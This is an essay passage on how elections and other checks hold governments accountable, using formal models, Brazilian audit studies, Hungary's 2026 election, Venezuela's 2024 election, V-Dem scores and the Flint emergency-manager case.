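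The remedy has another drawback, which matters more for contestation. Voters who judge a government by growth or average income will hardly notice an injustice to a few thousand tenants. If people vote by their own interests instead, the tenants will take the injustice into account, but the governor can do without their votes. Neither way of voting gives a small group much control over a decision that harms only its members.

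### Choosing better people

Ferejohn assumed that all politicians are alike, so voters can only motivate them. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, argued that voters also try to pick good types, meaning politicians who are honest and competent and who share the voters' aims. This fits some facts that the threat of defeat explains poorly. For example, many voters support term limits, even though a term limit creates the last term in which Barro's officeholder takes everything.

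The two purposes can conflict. A threat to dismiss a governor for one bad result is credible when any replacement would be just as good. But if voters believe the incumbent is better than the challenger, they have reason to forgive the result, and the incumbent can rely on that.

Probably the best argument for relying on elections is that they let voters select decent governors. A decent governor behaves well even when nobody is watching, which no threat of punishment can achieve. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) gives this argument some theoretical support. In its model, some politicians always make an effort and others are opportunists who may shirk. Voters can always obtain good results in the long run. When incentives are hard to provide, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and the good results come mainly from selection.

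A remedy that comes only in the long run may be too late for a family losing its home this year. People who rely on a governor's character alone are in the same position as a kind master's slave, even if they chose the governor well.

### When misconduct pays

The models can be reduced to a single comparison. The version below is a deliberately crude illustration and comes from none of the works above. A governor who is considering misconduct refrains if

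p × q × r × V ≥ B.

Here p is the chance that someone detects the misconduct. If they do, q is the chance that a forum hears a challenge and decides it on its merits, and r is the chance that a successful challenge leads to reversal or removal. V is the value of staying in office, and B is the gain from the misconduct. Since each chance is conditional on the earlier steps, multiplying p, q and r gives the chance that the misconduct leads to reversal or removal.

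Let V be 100, B be 20, and each chance be 0.8. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, or 51.2, which is more than B, so the governor behaves. Suppose the government then abolishes legal aid and tells tribunals to check only whether officials filled in the right forms. People detect as much misconduct as before, and a successful challenge is just as damaging, but q drops to 0.1. The expected loss falls to 6.4, which is less than B, so the governor now gains from misconduct. The election still takes place on the same date, with the same parties and an equally honest count.

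With the other numbers unchanged, q can fall to about 0.31 before misconduct becomes worthwhile, so a moderately unreliable tribunal may still deter it. But strength at one step cannot make up for failure at another. If q is 0.1, the expected loss is only 10 even when detection and punishment are certain. A single cause may also lower all three chances together, which is a particular worry with an AI governor far more capable than the people it governs.

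The formula overstates how well reversal deters a governor because it treats reversal as being as great a loss as removal. A governor who only has to undo a decision loses just the 20 it gained. Unless reversal is certain, trying is then worth the risk, just as dodging fares is if inspectors only ever collect the price of the ticket. To be deterred, the governor must risk losing something more, such as through damages, a scandal or the loss of a job. Reversal still matters greatly to the person who gets her benefits back, so a tribunal can be worth having even if it deters nobody.

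Reformers also cannot count on raising one of the three chances without changing the others. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters*, show that when voters become better informed or more rational, politicians change their policies in response. The new policies are sometimes worse for voters and sometimes reveal less about which politicians deserve to stay. For instance, a minister who knows that newspapers track hospital waiting times may neglect treatments that newspapers do not track.

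### One vote for hundreds of decisions

When a decision such as starting an unpopular war dominates a campaign, voters who can still remove the government act as a forum, so q should not fall as low as 0.1. A defender of elections could extend this argument to every decision, but it is much less plausible for ordinary ones.

Suppose a government makes 300 decisions in a term and gets 290 of them right. A sensible voter will probably re-elect it, and the ten bad decisions will stand. A voter who votes against it cannot indicate on the ballot which ten she objects to, and a new government may keep them anyway. A governor can take this into account. Suppose holding office again is worth 100 to him and committing an injustice gains him 20. If exposure of the injustice lowers his chance of re-election from 60 to 58 percent, his expected loss is only 2, far less than his gain. The loss is this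 small even though everyone knows about the injustice and some voters change their minds because of it.

Competition between parties gives voters somewhat more power over a government. An opposition party looks for grievances it can use, and in a close race the risk of losing 2 percentage points may make a government give way. Ministers may also set up complaint offices to keep small injustices from growing into large ones. But parties have little reason to help people whose votes they do not need, and a party that champions prisoners or recent immigrants may even lose votes.

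The calendar is a further limit, since a ballot four years away cannot stop an eviction next month.

### Citizens who wait for one another

All these models assume that a defeated governor leaves. Whether he does depends on what people would do if he stayed, and anyone who acted alone would be taking a risk. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. Officials respect people's rights when they expect enough citizens to resist abuses together, because respecting those rights is then in the officials' own interest.

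In Weingast's basic case, two groups of citizens face a ruler who can survive the opposition of either but not of both. Robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with the other is safer for the ruler than robbing both. The favoured group must then choose between accepting this bribe and making sacrifices to help the other group resist. If it accepts, the injured group cannot win and gives up. The arrangement is stable, although it leaves half of the citizens without secure rights, and the ruler may rob the favoured group later.

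Both groups would be safer if each defended the other, but to do that they must agree on what counts as a breach, and they usually don't, because their interests and their ideas of proper government differ. Weingast's main historical example is England in the 1680s. The Crown first used its powers against the Whigs, and the Tories largely went along. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and the two parties joined in removing him. The settlement of 1689 listed things a monarch was forbidden to do, such as levying taxes without Parliament's consent, which gave both parties the same limits to defend.

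A clear rule helps because everyone can see when a governor breaks it, for example by cancelling an election, and everyone knows that the others have seen it too. Most abuses are less clear. When a government changes a tribunal's powers or reinterprets a statute, some citizens will sincerely think it has done nothing wrong, and those who object cannot tell how many others would join them.

Courts, auditors and newspapers can make the vote more effective. When a court rules that the government broke the law, everyone learns at the same moment that the complaint was sound, so the ruling may bring together people who would each have stayed at home. This can work only if most citizens, including the government's supporters, trust the court.

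### What voters have done with the information

Brazil provided an unusually good test of whether voters punish misconduct once they learn of it. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of ten to fifteen auditors visited each municipality for about ten days. The federal audit agency then posted a summary of the findings online and gave it to the media.

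In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan compared towns that the lottery picked before the municipal elections of October 2004 with towns it picked afterwards. Their sample contained 373 municipalities with first-term mayors, who could stand again. In each report, they counted violations that involved rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated prices. In one town, a firm with no construction experience received 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million, and gave the mayor's family an apartment.

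On average, mayors whose audits came out before the election did only slightly worse than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect appeared when Ferraz and Finan accounted for what the auditors had found. A pre-election audit that found two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or about 17 percent, and one that found three lowered it by almost 14 points. In towns with one local radio station, a report of two violations lowered the chance by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Voters seem to have expected some corruption, and they punished mayors who turned out to be more corrupt than expected.

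The comparison of audit dates is convincing because a lottery set them, but corruption and radio stations were not assigned at random. Ferraz and Finan found that differences in education, population or political competition did not explain the results. They also found no sign that well-connected mayors got more lenient audits.

In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan used the same programme to test Barro's last-term problem, since Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms. Mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 percent less money than mayors in their final term. Mayors were not randomly assigned to terms, so differences in experience or character may explain part of the gap. The gap was wider where courts were less likely to punish corruption, which suggests that the prospect of re-election matters most where other checks are weak.

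Attempts to produce the same effect with information campaigns have mostly failed. *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (Dunning et al., 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a set of seven coordinated trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda. Research teams gave randomly chosen voters information about how their politicians had performed, for example through leaflets, text messages or videos. They published their plan for combining the results before they saw any data, so they could not select favorable findings later. The Indian trial could not be completed. Across the other six, neither good news nor bad news had a detectable average effect on whether people voted for the incumbent.

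In *Norms versus Action* (2019), Boas, Hidalgo and Melo gave voters in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco leaflets that reported whether the state's audit court had rejected their mayor's accounts. The leaflets did not change how people voted, although voters strongly condemned the same offence when a survey described an imaginary mayor committing it.

In Weingast's argument, it matters whether voters know that others have the same information. Someone who reads a leaflet at home does not know whether the neighbours have read it, while a radio scandal reaches the whole town and gives the opposition something to campaign on. A trial in Benin offers some support for this explanation. *When Does Information Influence Voters?* (Adida and colleagues, 2020) found that voters rewarded good legislators only when the campaign explained why the information mattered and spread it widely in the district.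 That is one pattern within a project whose overall result was null, so it is only a promising lead. Another possible explanation is that the audits exposed worse conduct than the leaflets did.

Surveys overstate how much voters punish corruption. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined the results of many experiments. Corruption reduced a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points when respondents chose between hypothetical candidates, and by approximately zero when researchers informed voters before real elections. Survey respondents can reject a corrupt candidate without giving anything up, but in an election doing so may mean voting against their own party.

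In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. Some candidates took undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported it. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percent of their vote share, but only 3.5 percent in contests with the combinations of party and policy typical of real elections. Only about 13 percent of respondents would switch to the other party's candidate if their own party's candidate took such a position. If surveys exaggerate how readily people punish misconduct, these figures may be too high.

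Graham and Svolik also looked at a 2017 election in Montana, where a Republican candidate for Congress assaulted a reporter the evening before polling day, after many people had already voted by post. He won, but a comparison of postal and election-day votes indicated that moderate areas punished him more than strongly partisan ones did. A single assault is a poor stand-in for an attack on elections or courts, but the pattern matches the survey. A 3.5 percent loss can decide a close race, but it will not threaten politicians who have safe seats or have already tilted the election in their own favor.

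The Brazilian audits did have a lasting effect, and most of it seems not to have come from voters. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that municipalities with an earlier audit had 8 percent less corruption when auditors returned, and that an audit made later legal action 20 percent more likely. It estimated that mayors behaved better mainly because they feared consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. That estimate depends on a model of how mayors weigh their risks, so it is less certain than the fall in corruption itself. But it suggests that courts played a large part in a success that people often credit to informed voters.

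## Elections in which challengers are held back

In the models of electoral control, a challenger can reach the voters, compete on roughly equal terms and take office after winning. Many governments hold elections but make each of these harder for their opponents. In 2002 the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way named this arrangement competitive authoritarianism. Opposition parties operate legally, candidates campaign in public, and the government cannot be sure of winning. But it uses the state's money, courts and broadcasters to gain advantages over its rivals well beyond the ordinary ones of holding office. Incumbents sometimes lose such elections, as the Sandinistas did in Nicaragua in 1990.

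Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept records of the bribes he paid. They are rare evidence of how much such a government would pay to neutralize each check on its power. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that the owner of a television channel typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician, and politicians somewhat more than judges. Channel owners could demand more partly because Montesinos needed nearly all of them, since a single broadcaster could inform the whole country, while he needed only a majority of the legislators and judges. In September 2000, a small cable channel that he had not paid showed a video of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori's government fell before the end of the year.

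### Tilting the field in Hungary

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally, the KDNP, won 53 percent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament, enough to change the constitution without any other party's agreement. Fidesz rewrote the rules repeatedly over the next 16 years, and much of what it did was legal. Its methods weakened different steps of the deterrence formula, from detecting misconduct to removing those responsible.

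Control of the media makes misconduct harder to detect, and people cannot object to misconduct they never hear about. In 2018 owners friendly to the Hungarian government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. The state was the country's largest advertiser and favoured loyal outlets. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the elections office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reports how the main public channel divided its news airtime during the 2026 campaign. The government received about 43 percent and the governing party, Fidesz, another 22 percent, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza, the main opposition party, received about 29 percent, mostly negative.

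Independent journalists could still expose a scandal. In February 2024 the news site 444 reported that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse at a children's home. She resigned within ten days. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider whose former wife had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, then broke with Fidesz and took over Tisza, an almost unknown party.

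Campaigning on a public grievance takes money. Hungary's parliamentary groups received 6.8 billion forints (about 18 million euros) in public funds in 2024, which they could also spend on campaigning. Fidesz got more than two-thirds of it, and Tisza, which had no seats, got nothing. Parliament abolished limits on campaign spending in June 2025. Hispán (2026) reported to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, that the State Audit Office planned to look for hidden campaign money mainly where it suspected foreign funding. Domestic groups that campaigned for Fidesz therefore escaped serious scrutiny.

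The government also campaigned with state resources. Since 2018, Hungary's campaign rules have not covered government communication. Orbán wrote to voters about the war in Ukraine on official letterhead, and the state energy company put up billboards that echoed his party's slogans. ODIHR received credible reports that voters in some poor communities were pressured through public jobs and social services. A person who could lose a public job for supporting the opposition has good reason not to challenge the government.

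Election commissions and courts could have corrected some of these abuses before polling day, but the government had weakened this check too. A two-thirds majority in parliament chose the seven permanent members of the National Election Commission for nine-year terms. ODIHR found that the commission rejected half of the pre-election cases on technical grounds, and that its decisions on the merits largely favoured the ruling party. Only an "affected party" could appeal, which made it hard for ordinary voters and civic groups to take a case further. Hispán adds that the Constitutional Court reportedly annulled several judgments in which the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, had found violations by public broadcasters and others.

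Finally, the electoral system made the government harder to remove. Voters elect 106 members in single constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 percent of the list vote and 133 of the 199 seats, the minimum needed to amend the constitution. Ten years later its majority redrew more than a third of the constituencies without an independent body, moving two seats from Budapest to the surrounding county. The old boundaries needed revision because people had moved, but many people the observers interviewed thought the new ones favoured Fidesz. Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026) cites an estimate by *The Economist* that Tisza would need to lead by about 6 percentage points to win a majority of seats.

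A hurdle of that size makes the threat of defeat much weaker. Suppose the government and the opposition are tied, and a scandal moves 2.5 percent of all voters from the government to the opposition, which then leads by 5 points. The government would fall on a level field but survive with a 6-point hurdle. It could therefore commit abuses that would make a government without this advantage lose its majority, even though voters knew about them and changed their votes.

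### The vote of 12 April 2026

Tisza won 53.2 percent of the list vote to 38.6 percent for Fidesz, on a turnout of 79.6 percent, the highest since the end of communism. bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026) reports a final count of 141 seats for Tisza, 52 for Fidesz and its ally, and 6 for the radical right-wing Mi Hazánk. Earlier reports gave Tisza fewer seats because it overtook Fidesz in three constituencies only after officials added absentee votes and votes cast abroad. Pollsters aligned with Fidesz had predicted that it would lead by 5 to 11 points. Those predictions could have served as a pretext for disputing the result, but Orbán conceded on election night.

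International observers rated the voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited, and did the same for nearly all the counts they watched. They concluded that voters had a "genuine choice" but that there was "no level playing field". Fidesz had skewed almost everything before the vote in its own favor, but it had not falsified the count.

Several things helped Tisza overcome the tilt. Prices had risen sharply, public services were poor, and the pardon had damaged Fidesz, which presented itself as the defender of families. Magyar toured the country and reached voters online, so he depended less on television. Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day* (2026) also stresses that several parties stood aside to leave one viable challenger. Only five parties registered national lists, the fewest since 1990. This solved the coordination problem that Weingast described,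 but it meant that green and socialist voters who wanted to remove Orbán had to support a party led by a conservative who had recently belonged to Fidesz.

The constituency system also hurt Fidesz, which had designed it. The system favors whichever party is ahead, and in 2026 Tisza won 96 of the 106 constituencies, so 53 percent of the vote gave it 71 percent of the seats. Magyar's government can now change the constitution alone, as Orbán's could. By mid-June it had ended the state of emergency that let ministers govern by decree, and parliament had limited prime ministers to eight years in office. But the election commission's permanent members can serve until September 2031 unless the law changes. If the new majority removes such appointees, it will use the same kind of power Fidesz used to install them.

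Orbán's defeat shows that Hungarian elections were not a formality, and his defenders can argue that a leader who loses an election and leaves office was never an autocrat. Authorization is more than nominal if a well-founded challenge can change a government's conduct in time to matter. Fidesz's authorization met that test on the large questions, because a big enough majority could vote the government out and did. It was much closer to nominal for a voter whose complaint the election commission rejected on a technicality, or for anyone whose grievance was too small to decide an election.

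One defeat also cannot show how much protection the vote gave in earlier years. In 2014 Fidesz led a divided opposition by a wide margin, so it would probably have stayed in office even under fairer rules. But under those rules, with 45 percent of the vote, it might not have been able to keep rewriting the constitution alone.

### A result nobody could enforce

Before Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, the authorities had barred María Corina Machado, who won the opposition's primary, from holding office. The opposition instead nominated Edmundo González, a retired diplomat whom few voters knew. Voting machines print a tally sheet at each polling table, and party witnesses can take a copy. Volunteers collected and scanned more than 80 percent of the sheets, and the opposition published them online. These sheets showed González with about 67 percent of the vote and President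 Nicolás Maduro with about 30 percent.

The electoral council nevertheless declared that Maduro had won by 52 percent to 43. It blamed a cyberattack for delays and did not publish results by polling table, which would have allowed people to check its total. A panel of United Nations experts examined a sample of the opposition's sheets and found that they had the security features of originals. If the opposition's published sheets covered 83 percent of the votes, González would have led by about 56 percent to 42 even if Maduro had received every remaining vote.

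The challenge to Maduro's declared victory was one of the best documented anywhere, but it achieved very little because no forum would act on the evidence. In August 2024 the government-controlled supreme court upheld the result. Security forces arrested about 2,000 people after protests in which more than 20 died. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

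In December 2015 Venezuela's opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly, and the supreme court then declared the assembly's acts void. The election was real, but the assembly could no longer constrain the president. By 2024 the government was willing to override the vote itself. If the tally sheets are right, Maduro's third term rests on a forged result, which is worse than nominal authorization. He could rely on the forgery only because his government had already disabled the institutions that might have rejected it.

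Maduro also had more to lose than Orbán. The United States charged him with drug trafficking offences in 2020 and offered a reward for information leading to his arrest, so leaving office could have meant prison. The armed forces stayed loyal to him too. The two cases show that a challenger's large winning margin is not enough to make a governor leave, though they are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most.

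American forces, not voters, removed Maduro from power. On 3 January 2026 they attacked Caracas, captured him and took him to New York to stand trial. The presidency passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, rather than to González.

### Counting electoral autocracies

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, classifies both Hungary and Venezuela as electoral autocracies as of the end of 2025. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections but lack the freedoms and fairness that would make them effective, whereas closed autocracies do not let voters choose between parties for the highest offices. V-Dem's category resembles Levitsky and Way's, but it also includes regimes whose elections are hardly competitive. Hungarian voters removed their government four months later, while Venezuelan voters had already tried to remove theirs and failed. Knowing that a country is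 an electoral autocracy is therefore not enough to predict whether its voters will be able to remove the government at the next election.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 57 were electoral and 35 were closed. About 3.8 billion people, 46 percent of the world's population, lived in electoral autocracies. Many countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, so the number of democracies could be as low as 74 or as high as 95.

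The figure of 3.8 billion people depends heavily on India, which has more than 1.4 billion. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, but Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022) notes that another index still classifies it as a democracy. Reclassifying India alone would reduce the figure to about 2.4 billion.

V-Dem also scores particular institutions, and its figures for the United States show contestation weakening while authorization holds steady, much as Dahl's two dimensions can change independently. On its index of legislative constraints on the executive, which runs from 0 to 1, the American score fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in more than a century. Nord and colleagues describe this 29 percent loss as a third. The score for judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84, and the scores for suffrage and clean elections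 stayed level.

The contrast is partly an artefact of timing. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in years when a country holds them, so the American electoral scores for 2025 describe the 2024 vote. The score for freedom of expression, which voters need to judge a government, had also fallen sharply, from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73.

Congress kept its legal powers to investigate the president and to decide how the government spends money. According to Nord and colleagues, the Republican majority mostly stopped using them, even when the administration cancelled spending that Congress had approved. Many earlier presidents also had friendly majorities, but the experts scored none of those years in the past century so low. Republicans could reply that voters elected a Congress that agreed with the president, and that allies have less reason to investigate one another. That agreement does little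 for someone harmed by an unlawful decision, who needs a body willing to look into it.

### Scores that rest on judgement

A figure such as 0.61 is an estimate that relies on expert judgment. V-Dem's own staff code plain facts, such as whether a country has a legislature, but outside experts, usually several for each country, answer questions about how institutions behave. For example, they rate on a scale from 0 to 4 how likely the legislature would be to investigate the executive and reach an unfavourable conclusion if the executive broke the law or acted unethically. A statistical model then combines their answers, adjusting for differences in how harshly and reliably they grade, and produces a range of uncertainty. The American score on that question fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025.

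Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, doubted that expert scores such as V-Dem's could establish a worldwide decline in democracy. They looked at measures that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little change over the previous decade. One possible reason for the difference is that, after years of news about democracy in crisis, experts may give lower scores to conduct they would once have considered normal. V-Dem's model can correct for one harsh expert by comparing that expert with others, but it has much more trouble correcting for a shift in standards that they all share.

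Members of the V-Dem team, including Knutsen and Marquardt, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that "seemingly objective measures often have considerable elements of subjectivity". A count of jailed journalists, for example, depends on who counts as a journalist and why the state jailed them. They also found no sign that experts who revised their old scores became more pessimistic. Freedom House, an American organization that publishes its own ratings, answered in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that it sees a decline because it looks at a wider range of indicators.

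In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng welcomed these checks but pointed out that none directly tests for a shared change of mood. They also observed that V-Dem itself separates factual from expert-coded variables and treats only the expert-coded ones as uncertain. They quoted a similar complaint from Levitsky and Way, that outsiders cannot replicate experts' scores and must accept them "on faith".

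The two sides disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. By V-Dem's own figures, the average country's score for liberal democracy, which combines fair elections with limits on the executive, is only 10 percent below its 2012 peak. When countries are weighted by population, the average is 30 percent below its 2003 peak. Little and Meng do not dispute that some countries have become less democratic, and they do not claim that V-Dem has misjudged any particular country.

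Their best question is why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have weakened the checks on them. Perhaps leaders are not attacking those checks more often than before, or perhaps they are, but voters punish them for it. Orbán's defeat in Hungary gives some support to the second answer, although he had governed for 16 years and voters had many other reasons to be angry. A president can also escape control by Congress for a whole term and then leave on schedule, in which case a count of how often incumbents lose would show nothing unusual.

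The evidence on Hungary depends little on this dispute, since the observers timed broadcasts and examined rulings. The American figure depends on it more, because that figure is based on what experts think Congress would do. Little and Meng recommend collecting more countable data, which for Congress could mean comparing hearings, subpoenas and responses to cancelled spending across several presidencies. Such a comparison could confirm that oversight had fallen, but it would not easily show whether members kept quiet because they agreed with the president or because they feared opposing him.

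## Voting for offices that do not hold the power: Flint, Michigan

From December 2011 to April 2015, Flint, Michigan, had a mayor and nine councillors chosen in fair elections, but those officials did not govern the city. Because Flint could not cover its expenses, the state's governor had given the city government's powers to a series of managers. In April 2014, under one of these managers, the city began drawing its drinking water from the Flint River. The water corroded old pipes, and lead from them reached thousands of children. Unlike in Hungary, where the government had made elections hard for its opponents to win, anyone could win in Flint, but the winners had almost nothing to decide.

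### A manager in place of the council

Michigan law has let the state appoint managers for insolvent cities since 1988, at first only to run their finances. In 2011, Public Act 4 extended a manager's power to everything a local government does. The Michigan Legislature replaced it with the *Local Financial Stability and Choice Act* (2012), better known as Public Act 436, which was in force when Flint changed its water source.

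Under Public Act 436, the governor decides whether a city is in a financial emergency and may appoint a manager, who serves at the governor's pleasure. The manager acts "for and in the place and stead of" the city's elected leaders, who lose their powers and pay unless the manager restores them. The manager can pass ordinances, sign contracts, dismiss department heads, and lock officials who disobey orders out of their offices and email accounts. The manager's financial plan must provide for paying bondholders in full. The manager must hold a public meeting about the plan but does not need the public's approval.

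The council could still object to some of a manager's decisions. It had ten days to reject a plan to break a union contract, borrow money or dispose of assets worth $50,000 or more. If it did, it had a week to propose an alternative with "substantially the same financial result", and a state loan board chose between the two. This process did not cover the choice of a water source. Even if it had, a council that wanted to spend more on better water could not have met the requirement for a similar financial result.

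A council could also remove a manager by a two-thirds vote, but only after the manager had served 18 months, and each new appointment restarted that period. Four people held the job in Flint between 2011 and 2015. None of them served 18 months after the act took effect in March 2013, so the council never gained this power.

Lawsuits were difficult too. The act made managers immune from liability and required the city to repay the state attorney general's costs of defending them. Flint residents who sued would therefore help pay for the managers' defence through their taxes. Residents could still reject new taxes, which required a local vote.

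### The law that voters had repealed

More than 200,000 people signed petitions for a referendum on Public Act 4. The petitions suspended the act in August 2012, but this revived a 1990 law, and state officials reappointed the same managers under it, according to *Phillips, et al. v. Snyder, et al* (Rogers, 2016), a federal appeals court's opinion on the later Public Act 436. On 6 November voters rejected Public Act 4 by 2,370,601 votes to 2,130,354, or 53 to 47 percent (Ballotpedia, *Michigan 2012 ballot measures*). Governor Rick Snyder signed Public Act 436 on 26 December.

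Unlike the old act, the new one let a city in a financial emergency choose among a manager, an agreement with the state treasurer, mediation with its creditors and bankruptcy. That choice did not help Flint, because the act automatically kept existing managers in office.

Public Act 436 also set aside $780,000 for administration and managers' salaries, and $5 million for consultants, lawyers and other help. The money had a real use, since the state now paid the managers, but it also prevented opponents from forcing another referendum, because Michigan's constitution does not allow referendums on laws that appropriate money for state institutions. Public Act 4, the law's predecessor, had contained no appropriation. Bridge Michigan's *RTW law and referendum just won't mix* describes an earlier case in which the state's chief justice wrote that the legislature's motive for adding an appropriation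 was irrelevant.

Nonprofit Quarterly's *Does Emergency Management Undermine Local Democracy* slightly overstates the effect of the appropriation in concluding that it barred voters from challenging the act again. Michigan voters can also propose their own laws, including a repeal. But a proposal needs signatures equal to 8 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, compared with 5 percent for a referendum, and the disputed law stays in force during the campaign.

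### Eighteen months of river water

For decades Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. In March 2013 the council voted 7 to 1 to join a new regional supplier, the Karegnondi Water Authority, which was building its own pipeline to the lake. The pipeline would not be ready for several years. Flint's manager at the time, Ed Kurtz, signed a contract to prepare the city's old treatment plant to use river water in the meantime, although the council never voted on using the river.

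The switch came in April 2014 under Darnell Earley, who had become manager in September 2013. The water plant did not add the chemicals that keep pipes from corroding, and the state's Department of Environmental Quality, which regulates drinking water, did not require it to. Residents complained almost at once about the water's taste, smell and colour. In October General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant because it was rusting parts, and bought lake water from a neighbouring township, an alternative most households did not have.

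That month, members of the governor's staff suggested in emails that Flint might return to Detroit's water. MIRS News Service's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016) quotes the later finding that this idea was not adopted "because of cost considerations and repeated assurances that the water was safe".

On 23 March 2015 the council voted 7 to 1 to "do all things necessary" to return to Detroit. Michigan Public's *Powerless Flint City Council votes to switch water system* reports that the one dissenter, council president Josh Freeman, worried about having to raise rates by 30 to 40 percent. Detroit had quoted a charge of $850,000 a month, or about $10 million a year, even if Flint used no water.

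The decision belonged to Gerald Ambrose, who had become emergency manager in January. In a statement that the City of Flint published, he called the vote "incomprehensible". He said that Detroit's water would cost more than $12 million a year and was no safer than Flint's, and that the city would do better to spend the money on lower rates or better pipes. His point about cost was reasonable, but he was wrong about safety because Detroit treated its water to control corrosion.

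Ambrose left in April 2015, but his decision remained in effect. Public Act 436 forbade the council to revise a manager's orders for a year after the state handed back control. Bridge Michigan reports that the terms of a state loan also barred Flint from returning to Detroit's water without the state's permission.

People outside government eventually forced the change. In July a reporter for the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan revealed high lead levels in the water. Researchers from Virginia Tech then tested hundreds of homes, and Mona Hanna-Attisha, a pediatrician in Flint, found that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had roughly doubled. State officials at first disputed both sets of results. According to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *MCRC Executive Summary*, the state confirmed Hanna-Attisha's analysis on 1 October, and Flint went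 back to Detroit's water on 16 October.

Residents therefore had some means of challenge, since the press and independent scientists had succeeded where the council had failed. But the remedy came almost seven months after the council's vote and 18 months after the switch. Because lead can permanently damage a child's brain, that delay means Flint fails the test of whether a well-founded challenge could succeed in time to matter.

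### Who was responsible

Snyder appointed a five-member task force in October 2015, and it reported the following March that emergency managers, not local elected officials, had decided to use the river. Its co-chair Chris Kolb told Bridge Michigan that "no one had checks and balances on those decisions". The other co-chair, Ken Sikkema, a former Republican leader of the state senate, described a manager with "virtually dictatorial control over a city" in Michigan Public's *Task force*. The findings are more credible because the task force put most of the blame on the administration of the governor who had appointed it.

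The task force nevertheless gave primary responsibility to the Department of Environmental Quality, which had misapplied the rules on corrosion. That mistake could have happened in a city with a working council. In a legal analysis, *Learning from the Flint Water Crisis*, Jacobson, Boufides and colleagues (2018) add that county, state and federal agencies all kept the authority to intervene while the manager was in charge, but mostly deferred to one another. The emergency manager law did not cause the poisoning by itself, but it took power from the one government body trying to end it.

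In 2019, five years after the switch, a federal appeals court allowed residents to sue Earley, Ambrose and several state officials for violating their right to bodily integrity. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed a similar claim against the state in 2020. In 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $626 million. The state agreed to pay $600 million of it, and most of the money was reserved for people who had been children at the time. The settlement avoided a trial, so it did not establish who was legally at fault. In April 2024, ten years after the switch, residents were still waiting for payment.

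The criminal cases established even less. Prosecutors charged Snyder, Earley, Ambrose and six others in January 2021. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the procedure used to bring the charges, in which a single judge acted as a grand jury, was unlawful. The prosecutions failed in 2023 without a trial.

### Would an elected government have done better?

*How Michigan's Bureaucrats Created the Flint Water Crisis* (Fortune, 2016) doubts that local control would have changed the outcome, because Flint's mayor, Dayne Walling, supported the switch to the river and deflected questions about it afterwards. In July 2015 he drank a cup of tap water on local television to show that it was safe. The article notes that he later claimed that he had disagreed privately and endorsed the plan only after the manager had decided. Whichever account is right, an elected government short of money might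 well have tried the river in 2014.

The evidence about 2015 is better, since the council voted to return to Detroit's water. But the councillors had no power and did not have to find the $12 million, and it is easier to vote for an expensive remedy when someone else must pay for it. A council with real authority might have hesitated over the cost, but unlike Ambrose, the emergency manager, it would have had to answer to the people who were carrying bottles of brown water into its meetings.

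In November 2015, voters punished Walling by replacing him with Karen Weaver. He was the most prominent official they could remove on their own, but he had held no power over the decision to use the river.

### A vote in the state as a substitute

Supporters of emergency management can reply that Flint's residents, as Michigan voters, helped elect the governor and legislature that made the law, and that the rest of the state had a legitimate interest in what happened to an insolvent city. State taxpayers may have to rescue a city that defaults, and its default can make borrowing more expensive for its neighbours. Snyder's best example, reported in *Emergency Manager System Comes Under Fire After Flint Water Disaster* (Groden, 2016), was Detroit, which its manager, Kevyn Orr, took through bankruptcy in 17 months. Even Sikkema thought the state would still need some form of receivership.

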